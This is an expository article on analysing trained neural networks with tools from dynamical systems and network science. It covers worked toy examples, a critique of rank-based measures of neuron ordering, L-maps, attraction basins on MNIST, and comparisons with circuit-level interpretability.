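# Deep Neural Networks as Dynamical and Network Systems: Measures of Neuron Importance and Information Flow, and Their Validation

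## What it means to treat a trained network as a dynamical or network system

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might encode the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, and the output might be a score for each label that could apply to the photograph or each word that could come next. Engineers choose the function's general form, and a training procedure adjusts its numerical parameters, billions of them in a large model, until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Because engineers don't set these parameters themselves, the trained network may work well without anyone being able to explain how.

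Some researchers approach this problem with tools from physics and network science. Physicists describe a pendulum or a gas as a dynamical system, which is a state and a rule that turns it into the next state. Network scientists describe a power grid or a brain as a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, and study which nodes keep it connected. Neither idea is new to neural networks. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) traces the lineage from John Hopfield, who in 1982 analysed recurrent networks (networks whose outputs feed back into themselves) as systems that settle into stable states, to David Sussillo and Omri Barak, who in 2013 looked for the resting points around which trained recurrent networks organise their computation. A recurrent network runs in time, so it is natural to treat it as a dynamical system. Most networks in use today have no built-in time dimension, so the analyst has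 to decide what to treat as the changing state.

### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight and adds up the products. This sum is the neuron's local field, also called its pre-activation. A fixed activation function then converts the sum into the neuron's output, its activation:

$$z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j, \qquad a_i = f(z_i)$$

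Here $a_j$ are the incoming activations, $w_{ij}$ the weights, $z_i$ the local field and $f$ the activation function. Most networks also add a constant, the bias, to the sum. A common activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights, which are fixed once it ends, while activations change with every input. Much of the disagreement between frameworks arises because some researchers look at weights and others at activations.

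The neurons in a deep network are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, each later layer receives the output of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the network's output. *Network dynamics-based framework for understanding deep neural networks* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studies plain stacks of such layers and describes them as "layer-wise iterative dynamical mappings".

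The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, needs one further idea. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, where an ordinary layer would overwrite its input:

$$r_{\ell+1} = r_\ell + F_\ell(r_\ell)$$

The running vector $r$ is the residual stream, and two kinds of component compute its updates. Attention brings in information from other tokens (in a language model, the earlier ones), while a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of ordinary neurons, works on each token separately. At any depth, the stream equals the starting vector plus everything the components have added so far. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this additivity central to interpretability research, because it lets a researcher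 split the computation into the contributions of single components. The split requires treating the normalisation steps, which rescale the stream before each component uses it, as a fixed factor for a given input.

The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons in the sense defined above. Inside an MLP, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the individual axes meaningful. No such operation acts on the coordinates of the stream, and as Barez and colleagues explain, one could rotate the whole coordinate system and preserve the computation. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, call the coordinates "units" for this reason, whereas Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, call them neurons and count 768 per layer in the small model Pythia-160M. The distinction matters because a measure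 that ranks single coordinates of the stream can give a different ranking after a rotation that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

### State, time and edges

A dynamical description starts with a choice of state and of what plays the part of time. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, sorts the possibilities for language models into three "clocks". On the first, the state is the residual stream of all the tokens and each layer is one tick; the weights and the input text stay fixed. On the second, the state is the full set of weights and each training step is one tick. The rule is gradient descent,

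$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

which moves the weights $\theta$ a small distance, set by the learning rate $\eta$, in the direction that lowers the error $L$. On the third clock the state is the text so far, and each tick draws a new token at random from the model's predictions and appends it. The clocks nest. Producing one token takes a complete run through the layers, and training changes the rule that both of the other clocks follow.

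One set of recorded activations can therefore yield different trajectories. *Chaos in reason* (2026) distinguishes "vertical" trajectories, which follow one token through the layers, from "horizontal" ones, which stay at one layer and follow the newest token as the text grows. Fernando and Guitchounts study vertical trajectories in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 32 layers. They read the residual stream at the last token before each attention step and before each MLP, which gives 64 snapshots of 4,096 numbers each. Zheng and colleagues fix a layer and treat token position as time, although their model reads existing text of 256 to 1,024 tokens instead of generating its own. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2021) used accuracy as a substitute for training time in *Characterizing Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks via Complex Networks*. They trained hundreds to thousands of small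 image classifiers and sorted them by accuracy on test images.

How literally terms such as "attractor" apply to a network depends on what is treated as time. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that draws in all nearby trajectories and holds them. The rule $u \to u/2$ has one at zero, since every starting value shrinks towards it. But the definition assumes that the rule can be applied indefinitely. A transformer has between 6 and about 100 layers, as Farid points out, and each layer has its own weights, so only a finite-time version of the concept applies across layers. During generation, the context grows with every token and never returns to an earlier state, so a model stuck repeating a phrase has reached an attractor only if the state is defined as the recent tokens alone. It is unsettled whether transformers show attractor-like behaviour across their layers. Fernando and Guitchounts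 report it in the lower layers of Llama, while *The Geometry of Thought* reports trajectories that oscillate rather than flow smoothly towards attractors.

Any trajectory is also limited in what it can reveal, because different computations could move the state along the same path. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) concludes that motion from layer to layer "under-determines the computation".

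Describing a network as a graph requires choosing its nodes and edges. The oldest choice of edge is the trained weight. In the weight graph of La Malfa and colleagues, neurons are nodes, and the weight between two neurons is the strength of the edge that joins them. This graph is convenient because it can be drawn without running the network on any input, but ignoring inputs is also its weakness. Three years later, largely the same group wrote in *Deep Neural Networks via Complex Network Theory* (2024) that measures based only on weights leave out the effect of the input data, and they added measures that sample inputs. One of these, "neurons strength", multiplies each weight by the activation that arrives and adds up the results, so it is the same quantity as the local field.

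A co-activation graph is built from a network's activations, without using its weights. Zheng and colleagues record the activation of every coordinate in a layer over a text and use the Pearson correlation between each pair of recordings as the edge, a method they adapt from brain-scan research. This gives about 0.6 million edges per layer for Pythia-160M and more than 26 million for Qwen2.5-14B, which has 5,120 coordinates per layer. The edges have no direction, and they can link two neurons that no weight connects if both respond to the same thing in the text.

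The computation graph is specific to a single input. Its nodes are the operations the network carried out on that input, and each edge has a score for how much it contributed to the result. This score is an attribution, an estimate of a component's contribution made without removing the component. Barez and colleagues describe a line of work that traces attributions through a model to explain its answer to a single query.

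### A network with two hidden neurons

A network small enough to check by hand shows how far these graphs can diverge. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ | $y$ with $h_2$ set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
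| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the weight graph, the edge from $h_1$ to the output has weight +1 and the edge from $h_2$ has weight −1, so the two neurons are equally important when measured by the absolute value of that weight. No edge connects them to each other, because they are in the same layer.

In the co-activation graph, $h_1$ and $h_2$ do share an edge, with a correlation of about 0.30 over the four inputs. Their connections to the output are no longer equal either, since $h_1$ has a correlation of 0.82 with $y$ and $h_2$ has one of −0.30. These correlations depend on the inputs as much as on the network. Removing the input (2, 1) changes the correlation between the two neurons to −0.50, even though the weights stay the same.

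The computation graph differs from row to row. The contribution of $h_2$ to the output is its activation times its output weight, which comes to −1 at (1, 0) and (2, 1). At (1, 1) it is zero, and the edge carries nothing. (In this network the calculation is exact because the last step is a plain sum. With further activation functions in between, it would be an estimate.)

All of these figures are correct, but depending on the measure, $h_2$ is as important as $h_1$, has a weak negative relationship with the output, or plays no role. Calling a neuron "important" means little until we specify the outcome that importance should predict. If that outcome is the change in $y$ when $h_2$ is silenced, the last column of the table shows that $y$ rises by 1 on two of the inputs and stays the same on the other two.

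That last column comes from an ablation, which removes or overwrites a component's activation and measures the change in the output. The result depends on the replacement value. Replacing $h_2$ with its average over the four inputs, 0.5, would have lowered the output at (1, 1) from 2 to 1.5, even though the neuron was already inactive on that input.

A perturbation is a milder intervention that changes the input, an activation or a weight while the rest of the network runs as usual. Lin and colleagues add random noise to an image and check whether the network still assigns it to the same class, and they base their notion of an attraction basin on this test. Fernando and Guitchounts replace the residual stream at a chosen layer with points from a grid and track how the later layers change it.

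For very small perturbations the Jacobian gives the answer in advance. It is a matrix of derivatives, and its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ tells how fast activation $i$ changes as activation $j$ moves. In the small network, the Jacobian of the hidden neurons with respect to the inputs is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \text{ at } (2,1), \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \text{ at } (0,1).$$

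The second row is zero at (0, 1) because $h_2$ is off there and a small change cannot turn it on. At (1, 1) the local field of $h_2$ is zero, where the ReLU has a corner and no derivative. If $x_1$ then increases from 1 to 1.1, $h_1$ rises to 2.1, $h_2$ rises to 0.1, and the output stays at 2. Without $h_2$, the output would rise to 2.1. A neuron that contributes nothing at an input can therefore still control how the network responds near that input, so measures of contribution and sensitivity may disagree even when both are correct.

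### Mechanistic analysis, and what collective measures would have to add

Mechanistic analysis, usually called mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain a model's behaviour by finding the internal parts that produce it. Barez and colleagues require such work to study the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them, rather than relying on correlations alone.

Researchers look for features and circuits. A feature is a structure in the space of activations, often a direction, that corresponds to a concept and affects related behaviour when strengthened or suppressed. Researchers moved to features because single neurons were hard to interpret, as many respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit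 in language models, in which two attention heads (the parallel units of an attention step) together continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

Researchers may test a candidate by ablating its parts, patching in activations recorded on a different input, or steering the model by adding a feature's direction to the stream. In the two-neuron network, for example, someone who studied the weights might propose that $h_2$ subtracts the amount by which $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$. If so, silencing $h_2$ should raise $y$ by exactly that amount, and should leave $y$ unchanged when $x_1$ does not exceed $x_2$. All four rows of the table match this prediction. The explanation also makes predictions for inputs that nobody has tried, which neither the size of a weight nor a correlation of 0.30 can do.

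Barez and colleagues caution that a circuit found in a large model may capture one causal pathway and miss others. Most discovery methods explain the choice of a single token, but much of the behaviour people care about unfolds over long stretches of text. Even a well-tested mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour.

Fernando and Guitchounts go further, arguing that systems of many nonlinear parts can behave in ways nobody could predict from the parts, so it is no surprise that existing methods have produced "only fragmentary insights". They want to study how the whole state evolves, as neuroscientists have begun to do with populations of brain cells. The argument has some force, but it rests partly on the comparison with the brain, which is weakest when it comes to what researchers can measure and change. Neuroscientists turned to population measures while they could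 record only a fraction of the cells and alter even fewer. In an artificial network, researchers can read every activation and change any of them. The use of a collective measure there therefore can't be justified merely on the grounds that more detailed measurement is infeasible.

The two approaches can be combined. A trajectory, a correlation graph or a ranking of neurons can supply the target for an intervention, and Zheng and colleagues do follow their graphs with interventions on the most connected coordinates. For every measure of this family, we still need to ask what it shows about a network that an analysis of features and circuits would miss, and how we would know that it is right. We can start on the second question by testing the measure on networks that people already understand, from toy examples like the one above to the induction circuit. If it picks out the wrong neurons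 there, we have no reason to trust it in a model that nobody understands.

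## Order-preserving and non-order-preserving transformations

Lin and colleagues describe a neuron by what happens to the ranking of samples that pass through it. They posted the framework in January 2025, and the terms below come from the July 2026 version. Their test case is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. A network for this task has ten output neurons, one per digit. Each image produces a local field in the neuron for "five", and sorting the images by that field gives a ranking. Lin and colleagues postulate that classification depends on this ranking, and that the layers between input and output reorder the images until the fives are at the top.

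This is a postulate because a classifier picks the largest of its ten output neurons on a single image and never compares outputs across images. Suppose an image of a five produces outputs of 3 in the "five" neuron and 1 in the "six" neuron, while an image of a six produces 4 and 6. The network labels both correctly, although the "five" neuron's output is higher for the six than for the five. Usually, though, the "five" neuron ranks fives above other digits, since training raises its output on fives and lowers it on everything else.

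### A fold made by two neurons

An order-preserving transformation (OPT) leaves the ranking of the samples' local fields unchanged, and a non-order-preserving transformation (NPT) changes it. A single neuron with a monotonic activation function can only preserve order. Neither ReLU nor tanh (an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1) ever falls as its input rises, so a sample with a larger local field can't have a smaller activation. ReLU creates ties because it sends every negative field to zero, but it never reverses the order of two samples.

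Two neurons together can do what one cannot. Take five samples with local fields $h$ of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and pass them through

$$y = \tanh(h+1) + \tanh(-h+1).$$

| $h$ | $\tanh(h+1)$ | $\tanh(-h+1)$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.762 | 0.995 | 0.23 |
| −1 | 0.000 | 0.964 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.000 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.995 | −0.762 | 0.23 |

The first neuron keeps the order of the samples and the second reverses it. The middle sample ranks third in both but first in their sum. The sum also gives $h$ and $-h$ the same value, so the pair folds the line at its midpoint. The fold depends on tanh levelling off, because with the identity in its place the sum would be $(h+1)+(-h+1)=2$ for every sample. It also depends on both neurons, because silencing either one leaves a ranking with $h=2$ or $h=-2$ at the top.

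*How and what to learn* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from largely the same group, tested this mechanism on a task with a known answer. The task used three images of 100 × 100 pixels, each its own class. All three showed the same disc in the same place, with pixel values of 1, 2 and 3 inside the disc and −1 outside. The local field of any neuron that reads these images is a straight-line function of the disc's brightness, so the middle image can never produce the largest local field in a single neuron. As expected, a network with 200 linear hidden neurons failed on the middle image's class. The output for that class, counted as positive when it had the correct sign, averaged about 0 over the three images, against a target of 20. With tanh neurons, the same network reached the target for all three classes.

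Feng and colleagues could then look for the fold neuron by neuron, because a task this simple allows only ten patterns of response, which they call modes. When they raised the target from 20 to 200, the neurons serving the middle class ended up in only three of the ten. Two of these are the pair in the table above, whose contributions cancel for the outer samples and are both positive for the middle one. The third lowers all the outputs together. This is strong confirmation of the fold, though on a task designed to have only one solution.

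In 2022 the group called the two cases the linear and nonlinear learning modes. The later framework redefines linearity by order, which suits networks whose neurons are all nonlinear in the ordinary sense but individually preserve order. It also makes the vocabulary awkward, because Lin and colleagues write of "OPT neurons" and "NPT neurons" and of the ratio between them. NPT is a property of the pair, since in the example neither neuron breaks the order by itself.

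The restriction to groups of neurons also does not hold for every architecture. Many current language models use gated units, which multiply two weighted sums. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest kind, the bilinear unit, which has no activation function. If both sums equal $h$, the unit computes $h^2$, and a negative output weight then puts the middle sample first without a second neuron.

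### The rank probability distribution and the L-map

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which neurons form pairs. Lin and colleagues therefore use a statistic computed over a whole layer, the rank probability distribution (RPD), which records how samples of a class rank in the neurons that should favour that class. The algorithm for a network with one hidden layer is as follows.

1. Run all $N$ samples through the network and store the hidden layer's local fields in a table $H$, with one row per sample and one column per neuron.
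2. Take sample $i$, which belongs to class $c$, and look up the weight from each hidden neuron $k$ to the output neuron for $c$. Keep only its sign, $s_k^{(c)}$, which is +1 or −1.
3. Multiply each column of $H$ by its sign. A high value now means that the neuron speaks for class $c$, whether its weight is positive or negative.
4. In each column, count the samples with a higher signed field than sample $i$ and add one. This is the sample's rank in that neuron:

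$$P_{i,k} = 1 + \#\{\,m : s_k^{(c)} H_{m,k} > s_k^{(c)} H_{i,k}\,\}.$$

5. Repeat for every sample, each time with the signs for its own class, and plot how often each rank occurs.

MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit. If a neuron separated the fives perfectly, they would all occupy the top tenth of its 60,000 ranks, and the RPD would fall steeply from left to right. If the neuron's field were unrelated to whether an image was a five, each tenth of the ranks would hold about a tenth of the fives, and the RPD would be flat. Lin and colleagues use the slope, which they call the gradient, as their indicator. They interpret a steep RPD as a high share of OPT, because most neurons already rank the right class high and the later layers need only keep the order, and a flat RPD as a high share of NPT. In the fold above, with the middle sample as the target class, the target ranks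 third out of five in both neurons, as this interpretation predicts.

In a deeper network, a neuron in an early layer has no direct weight to the output. Lin and colleagues supply one by pretending that everything after layer $\ell$ is linear. They replace each later activation function with the identity, and the remaining weight matrices multiply into a single one, the L-map:

$$M^{(\ell)} = W^{(L)}\,W^{(L-1)} \cdots W^{(\ell+1)}.$$

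Here $L$ is the output layer, and each row of $M^{(\ell)}$ belongs to one class. The sign of the entry in row $c$ and column $k$ replaces $s_k^{(c)}$, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

Networks with batch normalisation need a correction. Batch normalisation rescales a neuron's local field $z$ to $\gamma(z-\mu)/\sigma+\beta$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread of the field over the training data, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. These values are fixed after training, so the rescaling is linear apart from a constant and should be included in the product. Each normalised layer's matrix $W$ becomes $DW$, where $D$ has the factors $\gamma/\sigma$ on its diagonal. Omitting these factors can flip the sign of an entry in the product, since each entry sums over many paths and the factors weight those paths differently. A negative $\gamma$ for a neuron in layer $\ell$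 itself also reverses that neuron's ranking. The constants $\mu$ and $\beta$ shift all samples equally, so they do not affect the ranking, but they are needed to run the L-map as a classifier.

The L-map can fail at folds, the kind of transformation the framework is about. Suppose we add a layer below the fold, containing a neuron with activation $h$. The neuron reaches the output by two paths with weights +1 and −1, which the L-map sums to zero. The L-map therefore assigns the neuron no sign, even though the neuron completely determines the output. In a trained network the sum would rarely be exactly zero, so the neuron would get the sign of the small remainder. Feng and colleagues ran into this cancellation in 2022, when they multiplied out the weights from the pixels to the output and drew the result as an image. For the middle sample's class, the two modes that make the fold had values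 nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, so they almost vanished from the image. The pattern of the helper neurons that only lower the output remained visible. In an earlier version of their paper, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the L-map is only approximate when later layers contain NPT.

### Results on MNIST

The simplest network in the study has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 2,048 neurons and 10 outputs. Lin and colleagues report that it behaves linearly early in training, a finding with good independent support. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) compares a linear classifier with a network during training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, which estimates each step from a small batch of samples. It finds that the linear classifier accounts for most of the network's performance in the first phase. *Neural networks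 trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) gives a related account in terms of the data, in which a network first relies on simple statistics of its inputs, such as averages, and only later uses more complex ones. Neither result relies on ranks or on an L-map, so they support the finding of early linearity but do not validate the RPD.

Lin and colleagues compared ten-layer ReLU networks with a purely linear network of the same depth. The linear network reached a test accuracy of 92.37%, while the ReLU networks reached 97.14% with one learning rate and 97.89% with another. Nonlinearity therefore raised accuracy by about five percentage points on this task. The better learning rate raised it by a further three quarters of a point, which reduced errors by about a quarter.

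The framework explains such differences by learning phases, stretches of training in which one type of transformation predominates. According to the earlier version, a network with typical initial settings starts with OPT alone, and its weight vectors (the lists of incoming weights, one per neuron) cluster around a few directions. OPT alone may be enough for a small dataset that a linear classifier can separate. With more data, the network enters a second, mixed phase in which NPT also occurs, especially in the first layer, and the weight vectors spread out again. The 2026 version also describes a third phase, dominated by NPT, which long training can lead to. It recommends keeping a network in the second phase from the start.

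The toy images show why OPT should come first. Feng and colleagues built a second version of their task in which the three discs overlapped only in part, so the middle image had some pixels that the others lacked and a linear rule was enough. The tanh network then behaved almost exactly like the linear one and did not use the folding pair. More neurons began to cooperate only when Feng and colleagues raised the target output while capping the size of the weights. A fold takes at least two neurons with matching weights, whereas one neuron can exploit a linear feature, so training plausibly finds the linear features first.

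But the phases don't always occur in the same order. To study grokking, Lin and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, starting from unusually large weights. Its RPDs were flat at first, then steep, then flat again. They interpret this as the network being in an NPT-dominated phase twice, with very different test accuracy each time, and they note that such a phase doesn't determine how well a network generalises.

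Their most convincing experiment concerns the late layers of deep networks. In the earlier version, they trained a network with 23 layers of 1,024 neurons each, which reached a test accuracy of 98.6%. They then replaced all the layers after a given one with either a linear classifier or the L-map, a linear map built from the network's own weights. The linear classifier worked from an early layer onwards, so a flat boundary is enough to separate the digits after a few layers. The L-map worked only from a much deeper layer.

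A linear classifier that succeeds after layer five shows that the information is available there in a simple form, while a successful L-map shows that the layers it replaced were acting linearly. Between these two cut-off points, the network keeps transforming its samples nonlinearly even though a linear readout could already classify them. The RPD grew steeper with depth and was steepest where the L-map began to work, so in this network the statistic agrees with an intervention that can be checked by counting errors. Lin and colleagues call nonlinear early layers followed by linear late ones the "standard structure" and say that it is common with tanh-like activation functions at moderate depth and width.

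Others had found the same difference between early and late layers. In *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues showed that the first layers of deep image classifiers make the classes linearly separable, while the later layers, which they call the tunnel, compress the result and barely affect overall performance. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) reports that linear layers can serve the same role as the deep layers in a nonlinear network, pulling samples of one class together and pushing the classes apart. Lin and colleagues also saw samples in their 23-layer network gather around their class centres with increasing depth. They conclude that the linear layers can be removed because doing so hardly changes accuracy. However, Masarczyk and colleagues found that the tunnel made their networks worse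 on data unlike the training data, so layers that hardly affect accuracy on the MNIST test images may still matter on other data.

The last result concerns depth. Lin and colleagues varied the number of layers in networks between 128 and 1,280 neurons wide. Except at the narrowest width, accuracy first rose with depth and then fell, with the best results at about 6 to 8 layers more or less regardless of width. The RPD of the first hidden layer was flattest at about 6 layers. They infer that depth frees the first layer for NPT, which lets it extract information from more directions in the input, and that this is why moderately deep networks do best. (They also bring in the size of attraction basins, the subject of the next section.)

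The accuracy curve does not depend on the explanation, which is less certain. In a network of six layers, the first layer's RPD takes its signs from an L-map that skips several activation functions, and each added nonlinear layer can introduce more sign errors. Wrong signs flatten the RPD even if the first layer stays the same. This might explain part of the flattening up to six layers, but not the steepening beyond that. One way to test this would be to replace the L-map's signs with those of the Jacobian, averaged over the samples, because the Jacobian includes the activation functions that the L-map ignores.

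### When a flat distribution is not a fold

The framework infers its central quantity, the share of OPT and NPT in a layer, from the slope of the RPD. Feng and colleagues counted folding neurons in the toy case, but nobody counts them in these networks. The inference is not safe, because at least two things besides NPT can flatten the distribution.

The simplest is that the neurons have learned nothing. Before training, the weights are random, so the sign in step 2 is unrelated to the neuron's local field. A class that ranks near the top for some neuron is as likely to end up near the bottom after the multiplication as to stay near the top. The RPD therefore has no slope, and no group of neurons is cooperating yet. The same is true of neurons whose weights have barely changed in training, and a wide layer may have many of them. The algorithm keeps only the signs of the output weights, so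 a neuron with a weight of 0.001 influences the RPD as much as one with a weight of 1.

This bears on the network with large initial weights. Its RPDs were flat after it had fitted nearly all of its 1,000 training images, and Lin and colleagues conclude that it fitted them by NPT. They may be right, but large random weights also make an RPD start out flat, and it stays flat if the weights change direction little. A linear rule can probably separate so few images in 784 dimensions anyway. Plotting the RPDs of the untrained and trained networks side by side would help, as would removing suspected partners and checking whether the order reverts, as it does in the fold.

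Linear combinations of neurons can also produce middling ranks. For example, suppose two hidden neurons with no activation function have local fields of (3, 0) for sample A, (2, 2) for B and (0, 3) for C. The first neuron ranks the samples A, B, C and the second ranks them C, B, A. The summed fields are 3, 4 and 3, so B is second in each neuron but first at the output, like the middle sample in the fold, even though this network is entirely linear. This was impossible in the table above because both neurons depended on the same quantity $h$. When neurons depend on different directions in the input, as they do in any network of interest, a sample can rank first at the output by having fairly high fields in all of them. The slope of an RPD therefore measures how well single neurons can rank a class on their own. This is useful, but it isn't a measure of nonlinearity, which is how Lin and colleagues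 interpret the ratio of OPT to NPT.

*On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues, 2025) measures folding directly, without an L-map or any assumption about what a slope means. The method records which neurons are on at successive points along a straight line from one input to another, and counts how many neurons differ from their state at the starting point. Distance from the start always grows along the line, so if the count falls at some point, the network has folded the space in between.

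Their fold differs slightly from the one Lin and colleagues define, as a small ReLU network shows. Let two hidden neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$, and let the output be minus their sum, $-|h|$, which ranks the middle sample first. As $h$ goes from $-2$ to $2$, the number of neurons whose on–off state differs from the start goes 0, 1, 2. This count never falls, so by their measure there is no fold. Now add a second hidden layer with one neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.5-|h|)$ and so is on only near the middle. The count then falls from three at $h=1$ to two at $h=2$, which is a fold. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such a fold requires at least two hidden layers, because each neuron in the first layer switches at most once along a straight line. Rankings, by contrast, can change after one hidden layer, as the disc images showed.

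On MNIST, Lewandowski and colleagues found that the amount of folding changed little as networks got larger, but the share of paths between different digits that showed any folding rose significantly. Running both methods on the same networks would show whether a flat RPD goes with more folding, at least where the L-map isn't in doubt.

The evidence in the paper's main text all comes from fully connected networks on MNIST. Lin and colleagues say that the approach applies directly to transformers, but leave this to future work. It would need some adapting, because the L-map assumes that each layer's output passes to the next through one weight matrix. In a transformer, every component adds its output to a shared stream, and attention routes information differently for each input.

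### Next to a circuit analysis

MNIST is a good place for comparison because people have reverse-engineered small networks trained on it. Pearce and colleagues did so for networks built around a bilinear layer. The output for each digit is then a sum of squares,

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i^{\top}x)^2,$$

and they obtain the patterns $v_i$ and their importances $\lambda_i$ from the weights alone, without running any images. For the digit five, the two most important positive patterns detect the horizontal stroke at the top in different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. A strong negative pattern responds to an upward curve at the top right, where a five should have its stroke. Keeping only a handful of patterns per digit cost about 0.01% in accuracy.

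An RPD can show that fives rank high in a layer's neurons, but it doesn't represent strokes or curves, so we can't use it to predict how the network would respond to a five with its top stroke erased. Two networks could have identical RPDs but respond to different features.

The contrast is sharpest in a puzzle whose answer requires breaking the order. Stephen Casper trained a small network to sort MNIST images by a secret rule, which was whether an image resembled one particular "1" or its photographic negative. Images at both ends of this scale count as "true" and those in the middle count as "false", which is the fold from the table turned upside down. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* recovers the rule from the original network and supports it with interventions. When Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task, the single dominant pattern was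 the target image itself. An RPD could show at most that single neurons can't rank the "true" images by themselves. The puzzle would still be a good test of the measure, because the correct answer is known to be NPT.

The circuit analyses also have limitations. The method of Pearce and colleagues works only on networks built from bilinear layers, and they note that the earlier solution took a combination of techniques, knowledge of the dataset and a hint about what to look for. An RPD needs the dataset and its labels, but no special architecture or hint. Lin and colleagues could describe learning phases because one can compute an RPD for every layer of an ordinary ReLU or tanh network, at many points during training and across dozens of widths and depths. A circuit found in a trained network doesn't show when it formed, and repeating the search at every stage of training would be slow.

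In the 23-layer network, the L-map marks a depth beyond which the activation functions no longer matter for accuracy on MNIST. The layers after that depth collapse into one matrix with ten rows, so a circuit analyst might save some work by concentrating the search for a mechanism on the earlier layers.

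## Attraction basins and the explanation of grokking

The rank probability distribution describes one layer at a time. To describe a whole network, Lin and colleagues measure how much random noise can be added to either the images or the weights before the network stops recognising its training images. They call the set of harmless perturbations an attraction basin, and they use these basins to explain grokking, an abrupt rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy has become high. Grokking is a good test of the measure because researchers have already reverse-engineered one network that groks and know in detail what it learns.

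### Measuring the two basins

Each training image $x$ that the network classifies correctly has a basin in sample space and a basin in weight space. The first is the set of perturbations $\delta x$ for which the network gives $x+\delta x$ the same class as $x$. The second is the set of changes to the weights after which the network still classifies $x$ correctly. These sets are hard to describe in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so Lin and colleagues reduce each to a single number.

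1. Scale the pixels of all training images to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Choose a noise amplitude $\nu$. For every pixel of every image, draw a random value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiply it by $\nu$ and add it to the pixel. Set results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1.
3. Classify the noisy images and record the accuracy.
4. Repeat with larger amplitudes. The basin size is the smallest amplitude at which accuracy is 50% or less.

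For the weight space, the images stay as they are and every weight matrix $W$ receives noise in proportion to its own spread:

$$W' = W + \nu\,\sigma_W\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\sigma_W$ is the standard deviation of the entries of $W$, and $\varepsilon$ is a matrix of independent random values. The basin size is again the amplitude at which accuracy on the training images falls to 50%.

Two details affect how to interpret the results. First, most pixels of an MNIST image are black, and step 2 discards the negative half of the noise there. The remaining noise has a mean of about $0.4\nu$, so the background becomes slightly grey as well as grainy. Second, Lin and colleagues consider one or a few draws of noise enough because the dataset is large. This holds for image noise, because each image gets its own draw. But all images share each draw of weight noise, so testing more images doesn't average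 over draws, and the measured weight basin may fluctuate for that reason alone.

### Depth, width and training settings

In the fully connected networks that Lin and colleagues trained on MNIST, adding layers enlarges the sample basin and shrinks the weight basin. They use this to explain why networks of about 6 to 8 layers do best. In their view, the growing tolerance to image noise helps up to that depth, but beyond it the network becomes too sensitive to changes in its weights.

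Some of the shrinkage follows from the procedure, since every extra layer adds more noise. After $L$ wide linear layers with random weights, the correlation between clean and noisy activations is about $(1+\nu^2)^{-L/2}$. For $\nu=0.3$, this gives 0.81 after 5 layers and 0.42 after 20. Trained networks don't have random weights, but such a baseline would show how much of the shrinkage needs further explanation.

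Both basins grow with width. Lin and colleagues attribute the rapid growth of the weight basin to the usual initialization, which draws weights from a narrower range when a neuron has more inputs. But the scale of the weights can't have this effect directly. Multiplying a whole matrix by a constant also multiplies its noise, and in a ReLU network without biases the classifications stay the same. If the initial scale matters, it must do so by affecting training, for instance because small initial weights leave a smaller random component in the trained matrix.

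Lin and colleagues found that higher learning rates enlarged the weight basin throughout the range they tested, while the sample basin peaked near the learning rate with the best test accuracy. When they varied batch size, accuracy peaked while both basins were growing. Where the weight basin shrank sharply, accuracy fell quickly even though the sample basin was still fairly large. They therefore conclude that the weight basin must reach a minimum size, but that enlarging it further brings little benefit.

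Basin sizes also differ between digits. In a 23-layer network, zeros and twos had large basins and nines a much smaller one. Zeros and twos also had steeper RPDs and, according to Lin and colleagues, are easier to separate from the other digits with a linear rule. Even within a class, images differed: a slight perturbation made the network classify one "2" as a "3", while another "2" withstood much stronger ones.

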